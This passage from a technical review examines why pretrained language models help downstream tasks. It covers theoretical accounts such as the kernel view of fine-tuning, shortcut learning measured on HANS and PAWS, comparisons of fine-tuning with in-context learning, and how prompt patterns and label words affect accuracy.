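A different explanation is that the pretrained model has little left to learn. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) start by observing that many classification tasks can be rephrased as sentence completion. For example, a smiley is more likely to follow a positive film review than a negative one. Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review makes the difference clearer, because the next word will then often be an adjective such as "good" or "boring".

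To make this precise, let p*(s) be the list of true probabilities for each word that might follow text s. A task counts as natural if some weighted sum of these probabilities predicts the label with a small loss τ, using no weight larger than B in absolute value. Suppose a language model's cross-entropy is within ε of the best possible. Then some weighted sum of the model's own probabilities has a classification loss of at most

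$$\tau + B\sqrt{2\epsilon/\gamma}$$

Here γ measures how well pretraining covered the kind of text in the task. If film reviews made up a thousandth of the pretraining text, γ could be 0.001, and the second term would be about 32 times as large as with γ = 1. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which a small difference in cross-entropy implies a small difference in probabilities.

A good pattern can lower B. If the words that indicate the label have a total probability of 0.1, they need weights of about 10 to produce a clear prediction. If a pattern raises their probability to 0.5, weights of about 2 are enough, and the second term shrinks by a factor of five.

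Saunshi and colleagues tested this with a small, frozen GPT-2. A linear classifier given the probabilities of at most 30 chosen words scored 82.6% on film reviews, and 85.4% with a prompt added. Full fine-tuning scored 91.4% without the prompt and 92.3% with it. However, these classifiers had 6,900 training examples, and the theorem shows only that good weights exist, not how many labels it takes to find them.

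A verbaliser partly avoids that problem by fixing the weights in advance: +1 for "great", −1 for "terrible" and 0 for everything else. If those weights already work, no labels are needed. This fits the results of Gao and colleagues on SST-2, where their pattern did well without training, but not on RTE, where it was no better than guessing until training added about 18 points. The model must already have had information useful for entailment that its label-word probabilities did not yet reflect.

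### Recovering hidden information

Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, studied when information of this sort can be recovered. They assume a hidden Markov model generates all text. Such a model moves at random through hidden states, which might stand for topics or parts of speech, and each state emits a word with fixed probabilities. The label depends on how likely each starting state is, given the text. They also assume the pretrained model predicts missing words perfectly.

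The model's word probabilities g are then a matrix product, g = Wh, where h lists the probability of each hidden state and each column of W lists one state's word probabilities. If the columns of W are linearly independent, a linear layer can recover h from g, and from h the label. So training only a new layer on top of the frozen model (head tuning) can solve the task.

Independence fails whenever there are more states than words. Suppose state A always emits "good", B always emits "bad", and C emits each half the time. Being certain that the state is C gives the same word probabilities as an even chance of A or B, so no layer on top of those probabilities can distinguish the two cases. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real language probably has more hidden states than words.

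Prompt tuning, which also trains a vector placed before the input, works under a weaker condition. Roughly, only the columns for states that matter to the task have to be independent, because the trained vector can rule out the others. In simulations with 10 words and 4 to 30 hidden states, prompt tuning beat head tuning at every size, and it helped especially when there were more states than words. Wei and colleagues also weakened the conditions by adding a persistent memory to the text generator, which keeps the subject of a passage fixed while its grammar changes from word to word.

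The closest real method is WARP, which also trained only vectors. A written pattern may help in a similar way by narrowing what the blank can mean, but this is an analogy because the theorems concern trained vectors. The theorems also prove only that a solution exists, not how many labels are needed to find it. Wei and colleagues call the analysis of full fine-tuning a major open question.

### Fine-tuning as a kernel method

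Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) analysed full fine-tuning in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They proposed that with a suitable pattern, the weights move so little that the model behaves almost like a linear one.

Let f(x; θ) be the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" on input x. For weights θ close to the pretrained weights θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

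$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

where ∇f lists the derivatives of f with respect to each weight. One step of plain gradient descent on a training example x′ changes the weights by −ηχ∇f(x′; θ₀). Here η is the learning rate and χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to f, which was −0.27 in the earlier example with "Yes" as the correct answer. Substituting this into the expansion gives the change in the model's answer on x:

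$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \chi K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0) \cdot \nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

K is the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs look to the pretrained network. If K is positive, learning "Yes" on x′ pushes x towards "Yes" too. Adding up all the steps gives

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i)$$

with one number αᵢ for each training example. For 16 examples, training chooses 16 numbers instead of 350 million. In general that is still enough to fit any 16 labels, so accuracy on new text depends on whether K is larger for inputs that share a label. For Adam, which moves each weight by a similar amount whatever its gradient, Malladi and colleagues derived a version of K that replaces one of the two gradients with its signs.

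The approximation requires the gradients to stay nearly fixed during training. Malladi and colleagues prove that they do in the limit of an infinitely wide network, if the pretrained model would solve the patterned task perfectly in that limit. In that case χ starts near zero and the weights hardly need to move. A new classification layer can't meet this condition, since it starts with no relation to the labels. There is little evidence that the condition holds. From RoBERTa-base to the wider RoBERTa-large, the average size of χ fell on four of nine tasks, stayed level on two and rose on three. The larger model is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

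### How well the kernel matches real fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues computed the kernel for RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks and compared the resulting classifier with real fine-tuning. The table shows percent accuracy on seven of the tasks at K = 64. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Task | Pattern, no training | Pattern, fine-tuned | Pattern, kernel | New layer, fine-tuned | New layer, kernel |
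|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| CR | 86.2 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
| RTE | 53.1 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 54.4 |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 68.7 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| TREC | 27.4 | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 |

The kernel reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's score on 12 of the 14 tasks according to their summary, but on 10 according to another passage in the paper. Similar scores don't prove that fine-tuning works like a kernel method, so they also tested the approximation directly and found kernel behaviour on 8 tasks. The criteria were generous, since the linear approximation only had to recover half of fine-tuning's improvement and the entries of the kernel matrix could change by up to twice their own size on average. The approximation recovered 93% of the improvement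 on SST-2 at K = 64, but only 26% on SNLI.

TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA (short opinion phrases) consistently failed. Malladi and colleagues blame the patterns. The TREC pattern adds only a blank and a colon before the question, and putting "Maybe" between a premise and a hypothesis makes the text ungrammatical. This explanation is plausible but fits RTE poorly. The untrained model is close to chance on RTE, yet the kernel nearly matches fine-tuning there. On MNLI and SNLI, the untrained model is well above chance, but the kernel falls far short of fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues describe entailment as a deeper mystery.

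When the pattern for SST-2 was just the review followed by a blank, the kernel's accuracy at K = 16 fell from 88.3% to 78.3%, while fine-tuning still scored 88.1%. Fine-tuning can therefore succeed where the kernel account fails, presumably by changing the features themselves.

### Tests from 2026

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier work often assumed fine-tuning stays close to its linear approximation without establishing when it does. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained weights, and prove, for squared loss, that after training time t

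$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \leq C \, \|f_0 - Y\| \, \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

where ‖f₀ − Y‖ is the pretrained model's error on the training examples and C depends on how sharply the outputs respond to the weights. With no penalty, the last factor becomes t, and the bound grows without limit. A better starting point therefore keeps the weights closer to home, and longer training lets them drift. Too strong a penalty also hurts accuracy, so staying linear isn't a goal in itself.

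*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in a theoretical model, where nearly fixed features work best if the task uses the same features as pretraining, and learning new features works better if the two have none in common. Most direct measurements of kernel behaviour come from masked models, but *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports evidence of it in LLaMA-3-8B, a decoder model.

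If fine-tuning mostly reads out what a pretrained model already contains, a classifier on frozen features should do about as well. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, tested this with RoBERTa-large. Their system runs each text through the frozen model 17 times, mostly in different patterns, and collects internal features from 12 layers. It then fits classifiers whose weights have an exact formula, such as kernel ridge regression, and selects among 113 candidates by cross-validation and a validation set. With K = 16 and equally small validation sets, the average accuracies were:

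| Datasets | Frozen model | Standard fine-tuning | LoRA | Pattern-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 used to develop the system | 90.0 | 84.7 | 86.2 | 90.5 |
| 6 held out | 63.8 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 65.2 |

The frozen model came within half a point of pattern-based fine-tuning on the first group and within 1.4 points on the second. The result on the first group is biased in the system's favour, since Uddin and colleagues made some design decisions after seeing its test results. The system also uses many patterns while the fine-tuned model uses one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of updating the weights. Still, it's strong evidence that on such tasks most of the useful information is already in the model before fine-tuning. Uddin and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap exists because fine-tuning adapts the features, but they didn't test this. Adding features like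 those used in the tangent kernel didn't improve the results.

All 17 datasets classify single texts, so the experiment leaves out entailment, where the kernel often failed.

### Patterns, seeds and training length

Saunshi's and Malladi's theories both predict that a pattern helps more when it makes the label words natural continuations. The bare-blank result on SST-2 and experiments in which models learn from misleading patterns both go against a strong version of this prediction.

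Under the kernel account, a seed that only shuffles the same training examples should barely change the result, because fitting the αᵢ with a standard regularised loss is a convex problem with a single best solution. Drawing different examples changes the kernel entries and can matter a lot. On MR, another set of film reviews, fine-tuning with Adam had a standard deviation of 6.1 points over five draws at K = 16, compared with 1.5 for a kernel classifier on the same draws. Much of the variation in fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the training process, which the kernel account leaves out.

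Under the kernel account, extra training steps should change few predictions once the model fits the examples confidently, because χ is then close to zero. The account is most reliable early in training, the only stage that Malladi and colleagues' results for Adam cover. On AG's News, the kernel did nearly as well as fine-tuning, but the learning rate that scored best on the validation set took Adam outside the kernel regime. A smaller learning rate might have kept the model in that regime but lowered its accuracy.

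None of these theories predicts how many labels a new task will need, or which rule the model will learn when several fit the examples. For example, if two sentence pairs have similar gradients because both repeat the same words, the kernel will let the label of one influence the prediction for the other just as much as if they shared a logical relation.

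## Tests on data unlike the training examples

HANS and similar challenge sets can reveal that a model relies on word overlap when in-domain tests do not. In early few-shot experiments, extra labels made RoBERTa-large rely more on word overlap. Larger models did better in later experiments, but whether fine-tuning beat in-context learning depended on how the researchers chose a checkpoint.

### The word-overlap shortcut

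McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* and illustrated the shortcut with two sentence pairs that share the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." The hypothesis follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge." Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis, so a model that relies on word overlap predicts "Yes" for both.

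This mistake barely lowers in-domain accuracy. In MNLI's training set of 392,702 pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Of those, 2,158 are entailments, so the shortcut of predicting entailment is right 89% of the time when it applies. A model that used it on these pairs and got everything else right would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The 261 counterexamples are weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

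HANS consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Every word in the second sentence also appears in the first, and half the pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, and it reached 84% accuracy on that task. On HANS it was nearly always right when the answer was "Yes" but far below chance when the answer was "No". It misclassified every pair that only swaps the subject and object.

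These pairs are somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, but their accuracy was similar for both answers (75% and 77%), so word overlap probably didn't cause their errors. BERT failed because MNLI examples rarely required the correct rule, but it could learn that rule. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS.

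PAWS applies the same idea to paraphrases. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022) gives the example of "I ran from the Grand Canyon to California" paired with the same sentence with the two places swapped. In the version of PAWS built for models trained on QQP, 71.8% of pairs are not paraphrases. This is the majority-class baseline, and a model that always answers "duplicate" would get 28.2%.

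### Few-shot training can strengthen the shortcut

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested whether a pattern protects a model from this problem. With a pattern, the model starts from its own word predictions, which may already reflect who did what to whom. They trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI, SNLI and QQP with K from 16 to 512, drawing five training sets for each K, and tested each model on a matching challenge set. The challenge set for SNLI was the Scramble Test, which swaps the two sides of a comparison such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man."

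The table gives their median results over the five draws at K = 512. Scores are F1 for QQP and PAWS, and accuracy for the rest.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Pattern-based fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Same, with weight penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
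| Same, 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Training raised every in-domain score by more than 30 points but lowered every challenge score, with a gradual decline as K increased. The decline was worst on the part of HANS where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, as in the actor and judge example. Median accuracy there reached 100% on pairs where the shortcut works and fell below 10% on pairs where it fails.

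At MNLI's overall rates, a training set of 1,536 pairs (K = 512 with three labels) would contain about eight complete-overlap pairs that support the shortcut and one that contradicts it. A set with K = 16 would usually contain neither kind, so a model that learns the shortcut from so few examples is presumably learning a looser link between shared words and entailment.

More labels also meant more weight updates, so Utama and colleagues tested which of the two lowered accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the shortcut. They trained on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 passes, and on 512 per label for one to nine passes. In both cases, accuracy on these pairs dropped almost immediately and then levelled off. For the same number of updates, models trained on 32 examples per label did better on HANS than those trained on 512. The number of labels therefore seems to matter more than the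 length of training, at least in this range.

Their remedy was to penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained weights θ*:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{FT}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

L_FT is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and λ was 5,000. The weighting α rises during training and passes 0.5 after 60% of the steps, so the dominant term shifts from the penalty to the cross-entropy loss. The penalty recovered 5 to 8 points on each challenge set and lowered in-domain performance by at most 1.6 points. Freezing 18 of the model's layers, a cruder way to preserve what it had learned, improved results on HANS and PAWS but worsened the Scramble result and lowered in-domain performance more than the penalty did. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues later analysed a penalty of the same form.

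The penalty can preserve only what the pretrained model already does. Without training, RoBERTa-large scored only 12.6 points above chance on HANS, and the penalised model scored slightly lower. The basic finding held for three other patterns and three other masked models. For example, BERT-large fell from 55.4% to 50.0%.

### Full training sets, larger models and longer training

With far more data, the same RoBERTa-large mostly avoided the shortcut. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned masked models on all of MNLI and compared them after one pass through the data and after six. They used the word-rearrangement part of HANS and reported medians over six runs:

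| Model | Passes | MNLI | HANS, shortcut works | HANS, shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

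Between the first pass and the sixth, in-domain accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points, while accuracy in the last column rose by 11 to 67 points. Stopping training when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have missed most of this improvement. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the difference between the last two columns, which overstates BERT-base's improvement. Its average accuracy over the two columns rose only from about 50% to 53%, so it had mostly switched from always answering "Yes" to answering almost at random.

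PAWS was much harder. The best model, ELECTRA-large, reached 56.6% after training on all of QQP, which is 15 points worse than always answering "not a paraphrase".

Longer training helped here but not in the few-shot experiments, probably because the full MNLI training set contains 261 counterexamples to the shortcut and the model saw each one six times. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn better from such rare cases because of their pretraining. As evidence, they showed that RoBERTa-large's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 33% lower than RoBERTa-base's on unlikely sentences but only 8% lower on likely ones. Sixteen examples will rarely include a counterexample, so a few-shot model that avoids the shortcut must be drawing on pretraining.

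### Comparisons between unequal models

In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase anything the model learned in pretraining. Two studies from 2022 found it more robust than fine-tuning, but neither isolated the effect of the method.

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3, given 16 examples in its prompt, with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on full training sets. With examples from MNLI, GPT-3 scored 77.6% in-domain and 75.3% on HANS, a drop of 2.3 points. RoBERTa dropped 12 points, from 89.1% to 77.1%, but was still more accurate on both tests, which makes it the better choice here for HANS-like text.

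GPT-3 scored 73.7% on PAWS, only 2 points above the majority-class baseline, while RoBERTa scored 39.5%. GPT-3 also led on question answering in new domains, where its score was the same whether the examples in the prompt came from the original domain or the new one. Si and colleagues suggest that the examples mostly specify the task. But GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, and the two methods used very different numbers of labels, so the comparison can't show that prompting causes the robustness.

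In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated more than 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other question-answering datasets. Models that do better on SQuAD generally do better on the other datasets, so the researchers fitted a trend to the fully fine-tuned models and measured how far above it the remaining models scored. A model has an "effective robustness" of 5 if it scores 65 on the other datasets when the trend predicts 60 from its SQuAD score.

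Models that used in-context learning were well above the trend. Few-shot models fine-tuned to generate the answer, which is close to pattern-based fine-tuning, were more robust than models trained with a new output layer. Their effective robustness declined as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, but their scores on the other datasets may still have risen, since effective robustness also declines when the SQuAD score rises faster than the others. The best fully fine-tuned model on SQuAD scored about the same as the best in-context model on the other datasets and more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. LoRA and similar methods were about as robust as training all the weights.

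Awadalla and colleagues found no strong relation between model size and robustness under fine-tuning. However, Mosbach and colleagues point out that Awadalla's team didn't fine-tune models above 1.5 billion parameters. The largest models used for in-context learning had 175 billion.

### Both methods on the same models

Mosbach and colleagues removed this difference by running both methods on the same seven OPT models, which had the same pretraining data and ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the largest size their hardware could hold. They fine-tuned on 2, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples from MNLI, RTE or QQP, drawing ten different sets for each number of examples. They then used the word-rearrangement part of HANS to test the models trained on MNLI and RTE, and PAWS to test those trained on QQP. The main comparison used 16 examples for both methods because OPT's prompt length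 leaves little room for more.

Mosbach and colleagues tried choosing the fine-tuning checkpoint by best in-domain accuracy and by best accuracy on HANS itself. The table shows the average accuracy of fine-tuning minus that of in-context learning, in percentage points, for models of the same size. Below 1.3 billion parameters, neither fine-tuning nor in-context learning did much better than chance on HANS.

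| OPT size | HANS after RTE, in-domain choice | HANS after RTE, HANS choice | HANS after MNLI, in-domain choice | HANS after MNLI, HANS choice | MNLI, in-domain choice | MNLI, HANS choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 | +3 | −1 |
| 2.7B | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 | +8 | +4 |
| 6.7B | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 | −1 | −6 |
| 13B | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 | −3 | −7 |
| 30B | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 | −6 | −10 |

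At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning was clearly ahead on HANS whether checkpoints were chosen in-domain or on HANS. At 30 billion, the result depended on how they were chosen. With checkpoints chosen in-domain, fine-tuning was 2 points behind after training on RTE and level after training on MNLI. With checkpoints chosen on HANS, it was 6 points ahead after RTE and 10 points ahead after MNLI.

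Choosing the checkpoint by its HANS accuracy favours fine-tuning, because that accuracy fluctuates a lot during training and the highest value is reported on the same examples used to choose it. In-context learning has no checkpoints, so it doesn't benefit. The HANS-choice columns are best read as what fine-tuning could achieve if someone could identify the right moment to stop. Keeping the last checkpoint needs no extra labels. It often gave good HANS accuracy after fine-tuning on RTE, but usually poor accuracy after fine-tuning on MNLI.

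None of the averages at 30 billion parameters were high. In-context learning averaged 60.5% on HANS with examples from RTE and 56.7% with examples from MNLI, and only four of the ten draws of MNLI examples generalised well. Calculated from the differences in the table, fine-tuning averaged about 58% with RTE and 57% with MNLI when models were chosen by in-domain performance, and about 67% with either when they were chosen by performance on HANS.

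In-context learning outperformed fine-tuning on in-domain MNLI data in models with 6.7 billion parameters or more. At 30 billion, it led by 6 points when the fine-tuned checkpoint was chosen on in-domain data and by 10 points when it was chosen on HANS. On in-domain RTE data, the two methods were within 2 points of each other at that size. Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning outperformed in-context learning at 30 billion parameters both in-domain and out-of-domain. Their figures support this only for HANS, and only when the checkpoint was also chosen on HANS.

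The same experiments suggest that unequal model sizes could account for much of the advantage in robustness that Si and colleagues had earlier found for in-context learning. OPT-30B with 16 RTE examples in its prompt beat a fine-tuned OPT-350M by 9 points on HANS. But it scored 2 points lower than a fine-tuned OPT-6.7B, which is less than a quarter of its size. Nobody has repeated this comparison by fine-tuning GPT-3 in the same way.

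### Choosing a checkpoint with 50 examples

Both ways of choosing a checkpoint used large labelled test sets, which a user with 16 labels wouldn't have. Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested whether a small sample from HANS would work instead. They fine-tuned OPT-13B on 128 examples (from MNLI according to the paper's text, but from RTE according to a figure caption) with three data seeds. During training, they measured its accuracy on all the HANS examples and on a random 50. The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.99, so 50 examples were enough to distinguish the checkpoints that generalised well from those that didn't.

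Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on 50 examples works here because some runs changed their behaviour on HANS dramatically partway through training, which made the differences between checkpoints large. Accuracy measured on 50 examples has a standard error of about 7 points, so it can separate a checkpoint at 55% from one at 85% but could easily misorder two at 70% and 75%. The method also requires 50 extra labels, about three times the 16 used for training in the main comparison, and the user has to know in advance which shortcut to test for.

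### More labels, other models and the failure on QQP

As the number of labelled examples rose to 128, the smallest OPT models improved in-domain but still did poorly on HANS, much as Utama and colleagues had found for RoBERTa-large. The larger OPT models improved on both, however Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint. They attribute the difference between this result and Utama and colleagues' to RoBERTa-large's smaller size.

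Size can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa-large scored about 96% on the same part of HANS when Bandel and colleagues trained it on the full training data. RoBERTa-large may get worse on HANS over the first thousand or so labels and then recover once it has seen enough counterexamples. The experiments also differ in that Utama and colleagues kept MNLI's neutral pairs and used a masked model, while Mosbach and colleagues dropped the neutral pairs and used decoders. Training OPT and RoBERTa on identical data would help to identify the cause, but neither study did so.

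With 16 RTE examples, pattern-based fine-tuning did better overall than standard fine-tuning, and adding LoRA made little difference. Mosbach and colleagues also repeated the RTE comparison with Pythia, another family of decoder models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. At 12 billion, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on HANS by 6 points when the checkpoint was chosen on in-domain data and by 9 when it was chosen on HANS. At 2.8 billion, the two methods were level when the checkpoint was chosen on in-domain data, but fine-tuning led by 8 points when it was chosen on HANS. So in this model family too, the choice of checkpoint can decide whether fine-tuning has a lead.

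Neither method worked on QQP. Few fine-tuned models beat the majority-class baseline, and in-context learning with OPT-30B averaged 42.0% in-domain and 49.8% on PAWS, also below the baselines. Generalisation can't be measured in a model that hasn't learned the original task, so these runs provide no evidence about it. Mosbach and colleagues suspect that OPT was too small, since GPT-3 had reached 83.5% on QQP. But RoBERTa-large did well on QQP with K = 512, so model size is not the only factor.

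The label words might be another cause. The paper describes "Yes" as standing for not-duplicate and "No" for duplicate, the reverse of the natural mapping. This could be an error in the text, but if the experiments used that mapping, fine-tuning on 16 examples had to reverse the models' existing tendency to answer "Yes" for duplicates.

### Reversed facts and deductions

More recent controlled studies have compared the two methods on tasks other than classification. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught new facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, either by fine-tuning it on the training documents or by putting those documents in the prompt. They then asked it questions that required reversing or combining those facts.

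One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed "A Journey Through Time." The training sentences give the name before the description, and in the test the model must supply the name from the description. With all the sentences in the prompt, the model was almost perfect. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing, because it chose other names that had appeared as answers during training.

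In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on reversed comparisons between made-up creatures, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Its advantage was larger on syllogisms, such as concluding that all troff are yomp because all troff are glon and all glon are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on the syllogisms, perhaps because word associations alone can produce some of the right conclusions.

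The largest dataset was a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning did generalise to some reversals here, and related facts about the same categories in the training documents may have let the model infer the answer in another way. In-context learning was still moderately better overall. When the only training fact about a category was its parent category, both methods did poorly on questions about what followed from that fact.

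Lampinen and colleagues also made fine-tuning generalise better by prompting a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and deductions from the training data, then adding these to the fine-tuning set. This closed much of the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning, and in many cases fine-tuning then generalised better. The method takes extra computation before and during training, but afterwards the model doesn't need to read all the documents to answer each question.

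These results are consistent with the findings on HANS, because the two kinds of test differ in where the necessary information is. In an entailment task, the input contains both the premise and the hypothesis, so a fine-tuned model only has to learn how to compare them. In a reversal task, the necessary fact appears only in the training data, so a fine-tuned model must recover it from its weights, while a prompted model can read it in the prompt. The 16 examples in an entailment prompt don't contain the answer for a new pair, so a prompted model can't look it up there. Prompting's advantage in using new facts is therefore weak evidence that it is better at predicting labels.

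### Formal languages

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that natural-language datasets are too messy for a fair comparison, partly because pretraining may have included them, so they used artificial languages. A grammar generates each string by starting from one symbol and repeatedly replacing symbols, choosing at random among fixed rules, until only digits or letters remain. They gave the model up to 1,024 of these strings, through fine-tuning or in the prompt, with no instructions.

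To test what a model had learned, Ghosh and colleagues took new strings from the language and broke the grammar of each with a single edit. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct string than to a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using three draws of training strings for each experiment and each method's best number of passes through the examples.

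All the fine-tuned models exceeded 0.99, typically by 512 examples. In-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 examples, its average ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral models. Fine-tuning scored higher for most models given the same number of strings, though in-context learning came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning was also less sensitive to which symbols the language used.

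The out-of-distribution test changed between one and five of the grammar's rules. The two methods then did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. Changing the grammar changes which answers are correct, whereas HANS uses unusual inputs but keeps the same definition of entailment. A model that had learned the original language perfectly should assign low probability to many strings from the new one, so failing this test doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the model.

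Ghosh and colleagues also object that Mosbach and colleagues used a measure that isn't comparable between the two methods. The objection makes sense for raw probabilities of a text, which depend on the prompt and the weights, but not for accuracy with label words. Mosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct when the right label word was more likely than the wrong one in the same prompt. Ghosh and colleagues made essentially the same comparison when they applied their own test to MNLI.

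On MNLI, fine-tuning beat in-context learning both within a genre and across genres. This broadly agrees with Mosbach and colleagues' HANS results but not with Ghosh and colleagues' own result on formal languages, where the two methods tied once the rules changed. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to the ambiguity of what counts as a different distribution in natural language. They also suspect that some models had seen MNLI before, since Qwen2.5-7B did much better than the others, though Qwen2.5-7B may simply be a better model. The word-overlap shortcut still works when the genre changes, so the MNLI experiment doesn't show whether these newer models would do better on HANS after few-shot fine-tuning.

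## Experiments that change the pattern and the label words

A pattern can spell out the task as a question or add only a question mark, like the one Mosbach and colleagues used for entailment. To measure the effect of this choice, researchers keep the model and the labelled examples the same and change only the format. Some compare formats on a model before any fine-tuning. Others fine-tune a separate copy of the model in each format and test each copy in its own format. A few fine-tune a model in one format and test it in others, which is what happens when users phrase a request differently from the training data. Wording affects accuracy a great deal before fine-tuning and usually much less afterwards, when the label words and the position of the blank still matter.

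### Small changes to a template

Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with K = 16 in eleven formats (five for SST-2 and six for SNLI) and tested each model in the format it was trained in. The standard deviations were calculated across five draws of training examples.

| Task | Pattern | Label words | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | review It was ____. | great / terrible | 92.7 | 0.9 |
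| SST-2 | same | good / bad | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| SST-2 | same | cat / dog | 91.5 | 1.4 |
| SST-2 | same | dog / cat | 86.2 | 5.4 |
| SST-2 | same | terrible / great | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| SNLI | premise? ____, hypothesis | Yes / Maybe / No | 77.2 | 3.7 |
| SNLI | premise. ____, hypothesis | Yes / Maybe / No | 76.2 | 3.3 |
| SNLI | premise? ____ hypothesis | Yes / Maybe / No | 74.9 | 3.0 |
| SNLI | premise hypothesis ____ | Yes / Maybe / No | 65.8 | 2.4 |
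| SNLI | hypothesis? ____, premise | Yes / Maybe / No | 62.9 | 4.1 |
| SNLI | premise? ____, hypothesis | Maybe / No / Yes | 60.6 | 4.8 |

Removing the comma after the blank lowered SNLI accuracy by 2.3 points, and replacing the question mark with a full stop lowered it by 1.0. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviations, so they could be chance. Putting the blank at the end, without punctuation, reduced accuracy by 11.4 points, and swapping the two sentences reduced it by 14.3. The effect of the swap would have been hard to predict, because "An animal is sleeping? Yes, a dog is asleep on the porch" is natural English, and Schick and Schütze's own entailment patterns put the hypothesis first.

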